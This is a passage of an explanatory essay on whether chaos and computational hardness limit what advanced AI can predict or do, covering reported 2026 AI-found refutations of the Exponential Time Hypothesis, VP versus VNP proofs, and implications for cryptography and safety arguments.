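If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. A 14-day forecast would become a 34-day forecast. Forecasting 100 days ahead would require measurements about nine trillion times as accurate as the original ones.

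Faster algorithms don't change this. Once the forecaster has a good model of the system, the only thing missing is information that nobody has measured, so the limit doesn't depend on P versus NP or any similar conjecture. It depends on the doubling time, and in the atmosphere, errors in the smallest details grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so the real gain would be smaller than 20 days.

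Barak and Edelman's argument about strategy has the same form but no numbers. Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in forecasts of elections or company performance, so nobody can calculate how far ahead a more capable system could predict them.

A planner may also not need to predict very far ahead. Gwern quotes a remark, attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Nobody can predict where a riderless bicycle will end up in a minute, but a rider can keep it on the road by making small corrections every second. Someone who can observe and react every day needs forecasts of only a few days. Chaos therefore limits plans that must be fixed long in advance, or that depend on an action nobody can correct, much more than it limits plans that can change along the way.

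### The claims against the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Unlike the limit on forecasting, which comes from measurement, most limits in complexity theory depend on the assumption that nobody will find a faster algorithm. Many theorists have used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) as that assumption. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of the switch problem in which each condition involves at most three switches. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that solving 3-SAT with n switches takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero.

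The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) describes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) as the claim that computers have to try nearly every possible answer, which is stronger than what ETH claims. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a method from 1985 that takes roughly 1.618^n steps for n switches, while trying every setting takes 2^n. With 10^12 steps, the method can handle about 57 switches instead of 39. This didn't refute ETH, because 1.618^n is the same as 2^(0.694n), and a refutation has to show that the multiplier of n in the exponent can be as small as anyone likes.

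OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had found subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. Both companies' algorithms can also count all the settings of the variables that satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem than finding out whether there is one.

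Eurasia Review uses 2^√n to illustrate this kind of growth, although the real algorithms have different exponents. For 100 switches, 2^√n is only 1,024, compared with about 10^30 for 2^n, but for 10,000 switches it reaches about 10^30. Because 2^√n eventually outgrows every polynomial, an algorithm like this wouldn't show that P equals NP.

### What the checks cover

Both companies released proofs in Lean, the programming language used to check the Riemann proof. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time limit than its paper claims, but still enough to refute ETH. The website hosting Anthropic's paper labels it as mainly AI-generated and only partly understood by people.

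As with the Riemann proof, someone also has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. For ETH, this includes checking the definition of an algorithm and how its steps are counted.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are helping to organise an independent review. Williams had long doubted ETH in public and said he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain how they thought of the proof. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, OpenAI had three researchers spend ten days making its proof more readable before publication. Williams criticised the company for choosing these researchers itself rather than asking academics to appoint them.

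The review was still going on in late November, and Eurasia Review notes that taking part doesn't mean endorsing the proofs. The organisers plan to write a full, readable account, and to hold an online conference before the end of 2026. Cook had already declared ETH false on 27 October. That may well prove correct, since there are now other versions of the argument to compare. Shiva Kintali published a simplified version of OpenAI's proof almost immediately, and Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass released another argument against ETH on 25 November. The two companies' proofs are nearly identical, according to Geekweek, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two unrelated proofs would be.

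### How large the problems would have to be

Kintali's version makes it easier to see why the result may have no practical use. For any ε above zero, it gives an algorithm that solves a problem with n switches and m conditions in at most

C × (n + m + 1)^c × 2^(εn)

steps. The numbers C and c depend on ε. Choosing a smaller ε makes the last factor grow more slowly, but it can make C and c enormous. The algorithm becomes faster than trying every setting only when n is large enough to make up for them.

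Reports disagree widely about how large that is. Geekweek, citing a published analysis, gives at least 10 million switches. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) gives more than 10^10,000 for Anthropic's algorithm. Neither shows the calculation, and the two figures may describe different algorithms.

Even the smaller figure is far too large for either method to be practical. With 10 million switches, trying every setting takes 2^10,000,000 steps, a number with about three million digits, and the new algorithm takes just as many at the size where it catches up. Nobody could write down a problem with 10^10,000 switches, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

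These comparisons concern the hardest problems. Geekweek reports that existing methods begin to struggle at about 100 switches, whereas Gwern mentions planning problems with millions of variables that computers solve by translating them into SAT. The two are consistent because real planning problems usually have a structure that makes them easier. An attacker trying to solve one in December 2026 would use the same software as in September.

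Later algorithms could be much faster. Williams says the result might lead to far more efficient computing in many fields, while Impagliazzo expects almost no one outside his own field to be affected immediately.

### The claims about VP and VNP

In November, both companies made a claim about the permanent, a number calculated from a square table, that instead suggests a problem is truly hard. If the table has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc.

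For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. NDTV points out that for a 13 × 13 table, each formula has more than six billion terms. A standard shortcut finds the determinant with fewer than 1,000 multiplications and divisions. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, which would mean that the classes VP and VNP are different.

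Anthropic published its proof that VP ≠ VNP about six hours before OpenAI, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written programs had checked Anthropic's Lean proof, but Anthropic said when it released the proof that no human mathematician had checked it. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented and said it seemed to have moved decades of mathematical work forward in a few days. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the results could bring people closer to settling P versus NP, but he thinks settling it would probably need new methods.

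Even if the proofs are correct, they don't rule out any obvious danger. The theorem covers exact calculations that use only arithmetic, on tables that grow without limit. For tables without negative numbers, an efficient randomised method already approximates the permanent to any desired accuracy. Nobody has named a harmful act that requires the exact permanent of a large table.

### Relying on a conjecture

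Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on ETH. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. A typical theorem in these papers is that a problem takes exponential time if ETH is true. If ETH is false, the theorem is still correct but tells us nothing about the problem. The problem could still take exponential time, but that claim would need a new justification.

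The NP-hardness results for planning, persuasion and discovery are less likely to be undermined because they need only the assumption that P and NP are different, which is weaker than ETH. Neither the October nor the November claims settle whether that assumption is true.

Theorists believe hardness conjectures largely because skilled people have searched for fast algorithms for decades without finding any. This is good evidence about what people can find but weaker evidence about what a model can find, since models have now solved several problems on which specialists had made no progress for years. A limit that depends on such a conjecture is therefore least reliable for a system that does better research than the people who made the conjecture.

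Basing many arguments on one conjecture adds another risk, which is that they could all fail together. Suppose a company argues that 20 dangerous tasks are out of reach, and every argument assumes the same conjecture, which has a 90% chance of being true. There is a 10% chance that all 20 arguments fail. If each argument relied on a different, unrelated conjecture with the same 90% chance of being true, there would be an 88% chance that at least one failed, but almost no chance that all of them did.

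New algorithms can also change the resources side of the comparison. OpenAI claimed on 24 November that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices can grow as slowly as n^2.25, but no slower. For n = 10,000, that is 10^9 multiplications, compared with 10^12 for the schoolbook method. These figures ignore constant factors, so the real saving could be much smaller or nonexistent. But matrix multiplication makes up most of the work of running a language model, so a practical version would let the same computers do more.

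A false conjecture would do the most damage in cryptography. RSA, which protects much of the traffic on the internet, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), Aaronson wrote in November that he was virtually certain that AI companies had unpublished results that would break some of the cryptography now in use. He warned that he didn't know what the results were and that the rumours might have become distorted. He had heard that one company could factor large numbers quickly, but he later added that he was nearly certain only of much weaker results.

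Nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA by 28 November. Google had published a new factoring algorithm that week, which Aaronson considered theoretically important but of no practical use for breaking encryption. *AI #197*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, reports that US government agencies and a group of large companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. This kind of cryptography is designed to resist quantum computers, and it depends on conjectures about other mathematical problems.

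Defenders can leave a margin for better attacks instead of waiting for a proof. On a computer that tries 10^18 keys a second, a method a million times faster than trying every 128-bit key would still take about 11 million years. A method that halved the exponent would leave 2^64 tries, which the same computer could make in 18 seconds. Doubling the key to 256 bits would bring the work back to 2^128 tries.

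Complexity theory is useful in encryption because designers choose the size of the problem an attacker has to solve. Defenders don't have that choice with most of the other capabilities that worry people. They can't lengthen a protein to make its shape harder to predict, and they have no equivalent of a longer encryption key that would make voters harder to persuade.
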